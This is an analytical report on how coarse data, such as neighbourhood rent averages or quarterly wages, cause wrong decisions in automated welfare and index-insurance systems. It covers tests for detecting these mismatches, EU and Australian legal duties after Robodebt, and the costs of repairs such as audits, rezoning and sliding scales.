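Reviewers can learn about the system from every successful challenge if someone records why the decision was wrong. The most useful codes for these reasons separate figures for the wrong area, figures for the wrong period, out-of-date figures, typing errors and new evidence. Michigan used this kind of review to find that 72% of a set of reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter.

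Agencies commonly record only totals. OAIC, for example, may ask an agency how many matches it produced, how many it dropped after contacting the person, and how many it acted on despite a challenge to the data. From those counts, an evaluator can tell that something is wrong but not what. If the agency also records a reason for each case, the evaluator can search for similar ones. For example, if an officer finds that a flagged household in Elm pays 820, not the 1,000 that caused the flag, the evaluator can check the 1,999 other records that contain the same figure of 1,000.

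Reversals are a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose 40% of the people with unfounded rent flags respond, which is about the share who made contact in Robodebt's pilots, and all of them win. The agency would record 170 reversals when 975 decisions were wrong. Those 975 include the 551 households that the model missed, which have no reason to complain.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What a pass does not prove |
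|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Mismatches that someone has documented or remembers | Averaging or gap-filling before the data arrived | That the documentation is correct |
| Scan for repeats | Copied and divided figures | Adjusted averages; boundaries and dates that do not line up | That each value describes its own household |
| Small individual sample | Differences hidden inside data units; averages for the wrong group | Which households are affected; unusual distributions | That the remaining errors are harmless |
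| Flip rate | Decisions that depend on the choice of map, dates or resolution | Errors common to both versions | That the decisions are right |
| Stress test | Decisions that the known averages cannot support | Patterns that nobody thought to simulate | That real households vary as little as the invented ones |
| Sample against the truth | Wrong decisions, whatever their cause | Rare errors; people who do not reply | That small groups have the same error rate |
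| Reasons for reversals | Faults that nobody thought to test for | People who never complain, including those the system left out | That errors are rare |

The list and the scan require only access to the database and its code, so there is rarely a good reason to skip them. They can reveal a mismatch in a day but cannot measure its effect. Only checking a sample against the truth measures the effect directly, though the resulting count also includes errors with other causes.

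### Legal and documentation duties

European law comes close to requiring the list of inputs. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on data for high-risk systems. Developers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including "aggregation", and for formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also assess whether the datasets are suitable and identify gaps, but the article doesn't mention resolution or granularity.

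The clause about assumptions is probably the strongest basis for demanding that a developer disclose a mismatch. Using a neighbourhood's average rent as a household's rent is an assumption about what the data represent, so the developer should have to write it down. Mismatched data can more easily meet the other quality requirements, which are that datasets be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For example, a column of exact neighbourhood averages has no blanks or arithmetical mistakes, and it represents the city well.

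Article 10 also covers only the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. If a system involves no training, most of the article applies only to the test data. The article would therefore cover the rents the agency loads every month only if the same averages were in those datasets. The Act may not cover the invented model at all, because people wrote both of its rules by hand.

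These duties do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems that control access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so they would probably include software that decides who gets a benefit. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, a date the original Act had already set for systems in use before the new rules began.

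The delay leaves time to include data resolution in the standards. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems in use, including a template for their monitoring plans. That template could include a field for the reasons decisions were overturned.

#### Australia after Robodebt

Australian agencies must take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate, up to date, complete and relevant. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) explains this duty and adds an optional checklist. The checklist covers whether an agency has a strategy for outdated or unreliable data and a way to assess the scale of errors, but not what period or area each figure describes.

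The checklist also recommends testing a system on cases with known outcomes. This reveals a mismatch only if the test includes cases that vary within a single data unit, such as a quarter. Quarterly averages give the right result for a claimant who earns and declares 400 every month, but the wrong result for one who earns 1,200 in January and nothing in February or March, so the test set needs claimants with uneven earnings.

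From 10 December 2026, the privacy policies of agencies and many companies must describe the kinds of personal information they use in substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people. A policy that listed "income" and "rent" would seem to meet this requirement without revealing that the rent figure was a neighbourhood average.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a consultation on the idea, which ran until January 2025. In July 2026 the government said it would develop a framework, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

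Independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and create a right to a quick review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would also have to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and enter their systems in a public register. The Ombudsman could audit them. The page listed the bill as before parliament when Chaney introduced it on 7 September.

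Neither description of the bill mentions data resolution, though a risk assessment could cover it. The power to override the software would help the household in Elm only if the officer knew that the 1,000 on the screen was an average for 2,000 homes.

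## Ways to repair a mismatch and what they cost

Once the agency knows that the 1,000 on the officer's screen is an average for 2,000 homes, it can repair the rent rule by asking every household for its rent, estimating each rent with a model, making decisions about neighbourhoods instead of households, replacing the cutoff with a sliding scale, or asking only the households for which the average is likely to lead to a wrong decision. It can then recheck a random sample of decisions to see whether the repair worked. Crop insurers face the same choices, and researchers have estimated what several of them cost.

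### Measuring every case

Asking all 10,000 households for their tenancy agreements removes the mismatch completely, but takes about ten requests for each of the 975 wrong decisions it corrects. This repair works best when people already hold a document that settles the matter and a wrong decision would hurt them badly. It fails when people don't reply or gain by giving a false answer, or when collecting the data costs more than the decision is worth.

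Insurance for small farms has the last two problems. A farmer who is insured against their own loss has less reason to prevent it, and checking every claim is often too expensive (Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich, 2018, *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*). Index insurance avoids both problems but can miss real disasters. The same paper cites a study of 270 weather insurance products in India, in which sub-districts that lost their whole crop received an average payout of only 12%. *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition* (2021) cites a correlation of 0.14 between payments and yields there.

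### Smaller insurance zones

Insurers can match payouts more closely to each farmer's loss, without inspecting every farm, by basing them on the average yield of a small zone. But a small zone is easier to manipulate. Suppose a policy pays when the average falls below 70% of normal, and a zone has 20 farmers whose fields all yield 72%. If one farmer abandons the harvest, the average drops to 68.4% and all 20 collect. In a zone of 5,000 farmers, one abandoned harvest lowers the average by only about 0.01 points.

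In *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, Shenoy and Korb estimated how large a zone can be before its average yield protects farmers no better than a rainfall index. They fitted a model to maize harvests in Ghana's 138 districts from 2006 to 2011. Harvests tended to be good or bad together over distances of up to about 27 km. Average yield did better than rainfall only in zones of up to 34 km by 34 km. A zone that size has about 5,000 farming households, too many to collude easily.

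That limit depends on how well rainfall insurance works. Shenoy and Korb take a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and output to mean that rainfall insurance leaves 67% of the variance uninsured. If 0.33 is an ordinary correlation, the share explained is its square, about 11%, so 89% is uninsured and somewhat larger zones would also beat rainfall insurance. Their model treats each 9 km by 9 km tract as one farm, so it leaves out differences between neighbours.

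Smaller zones also cost more to measure. Insurers estimate a zone's average from crop cuts, which means harvesting and weighing a small part of some fields. Suppose an insurer can afford 200 crop cuts a season, and smaller zones contain slightly more similar farms. The total in this invented example is the expected squared gap between a farmer's yield and the estimated average of their zone:

| Zones | Crop cuts per zone | Variance of yields inside a zone | Added by sampling error | Total |
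|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 900 | 18 | 918 |
| 10 | 20 | 860 | 43 | 903 |
| 40 | 5 | 800 | 160 | 960 |

Going from 4 zones to 10 improves the insurance a little, but going to 40 makes it worse than with 4. More crop cuts would fix that, but farmers or taxpayers would have to pay for them.

### Redrawing the zones

Insurers can also keep the number of zones but move the boundaries, which usually follow counties or districts. Virginia Tech (2026) describes a December 2025 study that tested this with more than 13,000 crop cuts from Kenyan maize fields. The researchers used satellite data on rainfall, temperature, vegetation and soil to group places with similar growing conditions. They then simulated insurance with different numbers of zones, amounts of sampling and costs per crop cut.

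The new zones often performed as well as the administrative ones and sometimes better. An earlier version of the study, *Get in the Zone* (Benami, Carter and colleagues, 2024), reported that with equal numbers of zones, the new boundaries reduced risk only slightly more than the administrative ones. Their main advantage was the freedom to choose the number of zones. NASA Harvest's *Where to Draw the Line* explains that yields in western Kenya can vary a lot over short distances, so splitting a region removes only some of the mismatch while multiplying the cost of data.

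Another Kenyan study, *Breaking Boundaries* (Estefania-Salazar, Carter and colleagues, 2024), found much larger gains. It redrew the zones for livestock insurance in northern Kenya and raised the insurance's value to households by 60% to 200% without adding any zones. Its algorithm grouped places that tend to have their worst seasons at the same time, rather than places with similar averages, because those are the seasons when a policy should pay. The MRR Innovation Lab reports that the algorithm used 14 seasons of data to divide Marsabit County into 14 zones, and that the new zones tripled the value of a policy designed to pay every six or seven years.

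The two results are probably compatible, because the livestock study estimated losses from satellite readings of vegetation, which change more smoothly across a landscape than weighed harvests from separate fields. Redrawing zones can capture only differences that follow some pattern on the map. Stigler and Lobell studied Kenyan maize with satellite data and concluded in *Optimal Index Insurance and Basis Risk Decomposition* (AAEA) that even the best possible zone index could remove rather little of a farmer's risk.

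The livestock result is also based on only a few bad seasons. In 14 seasons, a policy that pays every six or seven years would pay at most about twice in each zone. An algorithm that chooses boundaries from so few events can fit them to chance patterns, so the gain may be smaller in later seasons.

### Estimating the missing values

Instead of collecting finer data, an agency can estimate them, either by kriging or with a model that uses other facts, such as a home's floor area. The estimate is useful only if the rule takes its error into account. If officials consider an unfounded flag four times as harmful as a missed one, they should flag a household only when there is more than an 80% chance that its rent is over 900. In Elm, where rents average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 125, the chance is 79%, so the average alone would not justify flagging any household. If a model reduced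 the typical error to 60, the agency could flag households with a predicted rent above about 950.

Models estimate a missing value best when it follows data the agency already has, and worst in unusual cases, which may matter most. Flatnes and colleagues used satellite images to predict average rice yields in ten zones in Tanzania. The model explained 42% of the variation in yields and detected 22 of the 25 cases in which a zone lost more than 5% of its yield in a season. But in the four cases where the loss exceeded 25%, it never predicted a loss above 20%. One possible reason is that drought reduces a rice plant's grain before it kills the leaves, so the field still looks green from space.

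### Deciding about the group

If the data describe neighbourhoods, the agency can make decisions about neighbourhoods. For example, it could open an advice office in Elm instead of investigating people who live there. An insurer could sell one policy to a cooperative whose members farm across the whole zone, and let the members divide the payout. The average is then the right figure, although somebody still has to decide who in the group gets help.

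One repair is to give aid to whole groups. In Shirali, Abebe and Hardt's model, small budgets and high inequality between groups favoured this approach. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* adds that expensive data, low average welfare and individual welfare that is hard to predict also favour it. It works worst for a group in which few people need help.

Homes at high risk of eviction can be widely spread even in a segregated city. *Who Pays the RENT?* models outreach workers in St. Louis who go door to door to prevent evictions. It compares visiting every property in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk homes to visiting only the high-risk homes, and it accounts for travel being shorter within a neighbourhood than between neighbourhoods. Visiting only high-risk homes reached considerably more of them, even though St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States.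 An agency should therefore calculate the between-unit share for the risk it is trying to reduce, not for income or race.

A group decision is also no use for an accusation. The agency cannot recover an overpayment from a neighbourhood.

### Softening the rule

An agency that cannot improve its data can make the rule less sensitive to them. For example, the relief programme could replace its grant of 200 for incomes under 1,000 with a sliding scale. Households with incomes up to 800 would get the full 200, and the grant would then shrink steadily to zero at 1,200. If the programme still used district averages, every household in district A would get 150 and every household in district B would get 50.

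| Rule | Households with the wrong amount | Largest error | Total of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1,000 | 3 of 8 | 200 | 600 |
| Sliding scale from 800 to 1,200 | 8 of 8 | 150 | 650 |

The scale replaces a few large errors with many smaller ones, and here the total error rises slightly. It would do better if incomes within each district were closer together. The scale also makes payments steadier. If a district's average rises from 990 to 1,010, each household loses 10 under the scale and 200 under the cutoff. The American rainfall programme already uses a scale like this. With 90% coverage, an index of 89% triggers a payment of about 1% of the insured value.

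Sometimes a narrower change is enough. Britain, for example, allowed officials to move one of two monthly wages that fell in the same Universal Credit period into another period. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate on a patient or offer a university place, can't be softened.

### Asking people near the cutoff

The average misjudges few people in neighbourhoods far from the cutoff. The agency can therefore let the software decide there and ask for a tenancy agreement only where mistakes are common. Using the error rates predicted from the sample of rents, and assuming that everybody answers, asking would have these results:

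| Neighbourhood | Recorded rent | Households asked | Wrong decisions avoided | Questions per wrong decision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock and Elm | 800 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 848 | 5 |
| Castle | 700 | 2,000 | 110 | 18 |
| Brook | 600 | 2,000 | 16 | 125 |
| Ashby | 500 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Asking people only in Dock and Elm would remove 87% of the errors for 40% of the cost of asking everyone. The repair fails if the agency treats a missing reply as an answer, as the department did in Robodebt.

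### Audits of insurance losses

An audit clause in an index insurance contract lets farmers' reports of a loss trigger a check of actual yields. In the audits that the MRR Innovation Lab suggests, an agronomist takes crop cuts after farmers report a loss, and the insurer pays every insured farmer in the zone if its average yield is low enough. Some insurers already make goodwill payments after an index fails, but farmers cannot count on them.

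Flatnes and colleagues simulated an audit clause using the harvests that 323 Tanzanian rice farmers remembered from 2003 to 2012. Payouts based on satellite data alone were within five percentage points of the zone's actual loss 65% of the time, too low 20% of the time and too high 15% of the time. The researchers scored how much of the policy's value farmers lost because the index misread their zone, from 0 (as good as measuring the zone's average exactly) to 1 (no better than no insurance). The satellite policy scored 0.53, and adding audits lowered the score to 0.15. Audits improved the score by less, 0.16, in a calculation that ignored differences between farmers in the same zone.

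They also estimated the share of farmers who would benefit from buying each policy at a realistic price:

| Policy | Farmers who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Crop cuts in every zone every season | 16% |
| Satellite data only | 27% |
| Satellite data with audits on request | 36% |

The paper's abstract gives 22% for the satellite policy. These figures come from simulations rather than actual sales. Audits were worth their cost only when the zone's actual loss exceeded the predicted loss by at least 15 to 20 points. To discourage weak requests, the contract could charge farmers for audits that find no additional loss.

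An audit checks the zone, so it does not help a farmer whose crop fails while the neighbours' crops survive. In the simulation, the satellite policy paid farmers who lost everything an average of 7% of their normal yield, after premiums. Even a policy that measured every zone's average exactly would have paid them only 19%, and the audited policy paid slightly less.

The clause also has to suit the people who would use it. *Bundling Risk Management Technologies to Improve Agricultural Productivity* (Carter, 2017) describes a trial in Mozambique and Tanzania that told farmers about 100 days after planting whether the index would pay. An audit followed if at least half of them complained. In Zambia in 2022, about 75% of insured farmers did not know they were insured, according to research cited in Columbia SIPA's *Building Farmer Resilience* (2026). Too few insured farmers knew about their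 cover to trigger an audit under a 50% rule.

IRI (2023), a climate research institute at Columbia University, proposed that Zambia rely on the government's local farming officers instead. Audits would take place where the weather index paid nothing but officers reported conditions much worse than usual. In the 2021/22 season, this rule would have selected 25 districts, about half of them correctly, and needed a fifth as many yield measurements as a national survey. IRI estimated that the weather index alone covered about 30% of the bad years that farmers remembered, and that audits would raise this to 50–60%. Claims, and so premiums, would rise by about 25%.

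*Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) suggests a similar mixture, in which ordinary loss assessment replaces the index in cases with high basis risk.

### False precision

Switching to finer data can give worse answers if the locations matched to it are wrong. *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (Michler, Josephson and colleagues, 2026) points out that two large international household survey programmes protect privacy by moving rural locations by up to 5 km before publishing them. If every distance up to 5 km is equally likely, the published point falls in the wrong cell about 11% of the time on a rainfall grid with 27-km squares, 53% on a 5-km grid and 98% on a 250-metre vegetation map.

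Using the wrong cell matters little on a rainfall map, because neighbouring cells usually have similar weather, but it matters a great deal on a crop map, where the next cell may be a forest. Michler and colleagues cite a study in which poorly recorded field locations led satellite models to overestimate the area planted with maize by up to 24%. Recording the full outline or all the corners of each field gave better results than recording a single point.

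Some fine-resolution values are also estimates that look like measurements, such as those in rainfall grids built from few weather stations. Michler and colleagues warn that treating such estimates as observations makes results look more certain than they are. They add that no method of filling the gaps will help if the stations do not represent the area. An agency that switched from an openly coarse district average to such a grid could make equally bad decisions and defend them with more confidence.

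### The conflict with privacy

Publishing data for smaller areas can also make people easier to identify. *Disclosure risk in a geo-spatial setting* (de Wolf, 2026) starts by measuring the risk of identifying a person on a published map as 1 divided by the number of people in the region. Replacing a region with a smaller populated part of it never lowers this risk and usually raises it. The chance of picking the right household at random is 0.5% in a block of 200 households and 25% in a building of four.

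This measure depends on where the region boundaries are drawn. Moving a small region slightly can reduce the number of people in it from three to two, which raises the risk from a third to a half. De Wolf's alternative draws the smallest circle around a person that contains a chosen number of people, such as ten, and treats a larger circle as a higher risk. The risk depends mainly on how densely people live. A map of 100-metre squares might be safe in a city but expose a single farm in the countryside, so a statistics office should not publish the same resolution everywhere.

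These are strong reasons not to publish fine data, but weaker reasons not to use them in a decision. The agency can ask a household in Elm for its tenancy agreement, record only whether the rent is over 900, and publish nothing. If it asks only in Dock and Elm, it collects 4,000 rents instead of 10,000. Coarse data can also be more intrusive, because people who are wrongly suspected have to prove their innocence, as happened under Robodebt.

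*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* tests whether protecting privacy is a reason for an agency to make decisions about groups rather than individuals. Its methods limit how much any one person's data can affect what others learn, and each person finds out privately whether they will receive aid. For large populations, this protection made individual targeting only slightly less efficient, and its strictness had little effect on whether group or individual targeting was better. Neighbours who see somebody receive poverty relief can still infer that the person is poor.

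### Choosing a repair

Asking people is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

$$a\,p\,H > c$$

Asking people directly is worthwhile when *apH* > *c*, where *a* is the share of people who answer, *p* is the share for whom a decision based on the average is wrong, *H* is the harm of one wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of asking one person, including the intrusion. For a cutoff at the median and a between-unit share of 0.9, *p* is about 10%, so the harm must be more than 10 times the cost if everyone answers. If only 40% answer, it must be more than 25 times the cost. With a between-unit share of 0.2 and everyone answering, three times is enough.

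1. If the decision accuses someone or could do lasting harm, get the fact about that person first, and take no action without it.
2. For other decisions, ask wherever the harm prevented exceeds the cost, starting with the data units closest to the cutoff.
3. If asking costs too much, use a model that has reduced errors in a test on individual cases, or decide about the whole group.
4. If the decision must still be about individuals and the data cannot improve, replace the cutoff with a sliding scale where the law allows it.
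5. If the between-unit share is high and a mistake is cheap and easy to reverse, keep the average and tell people how to correct it.
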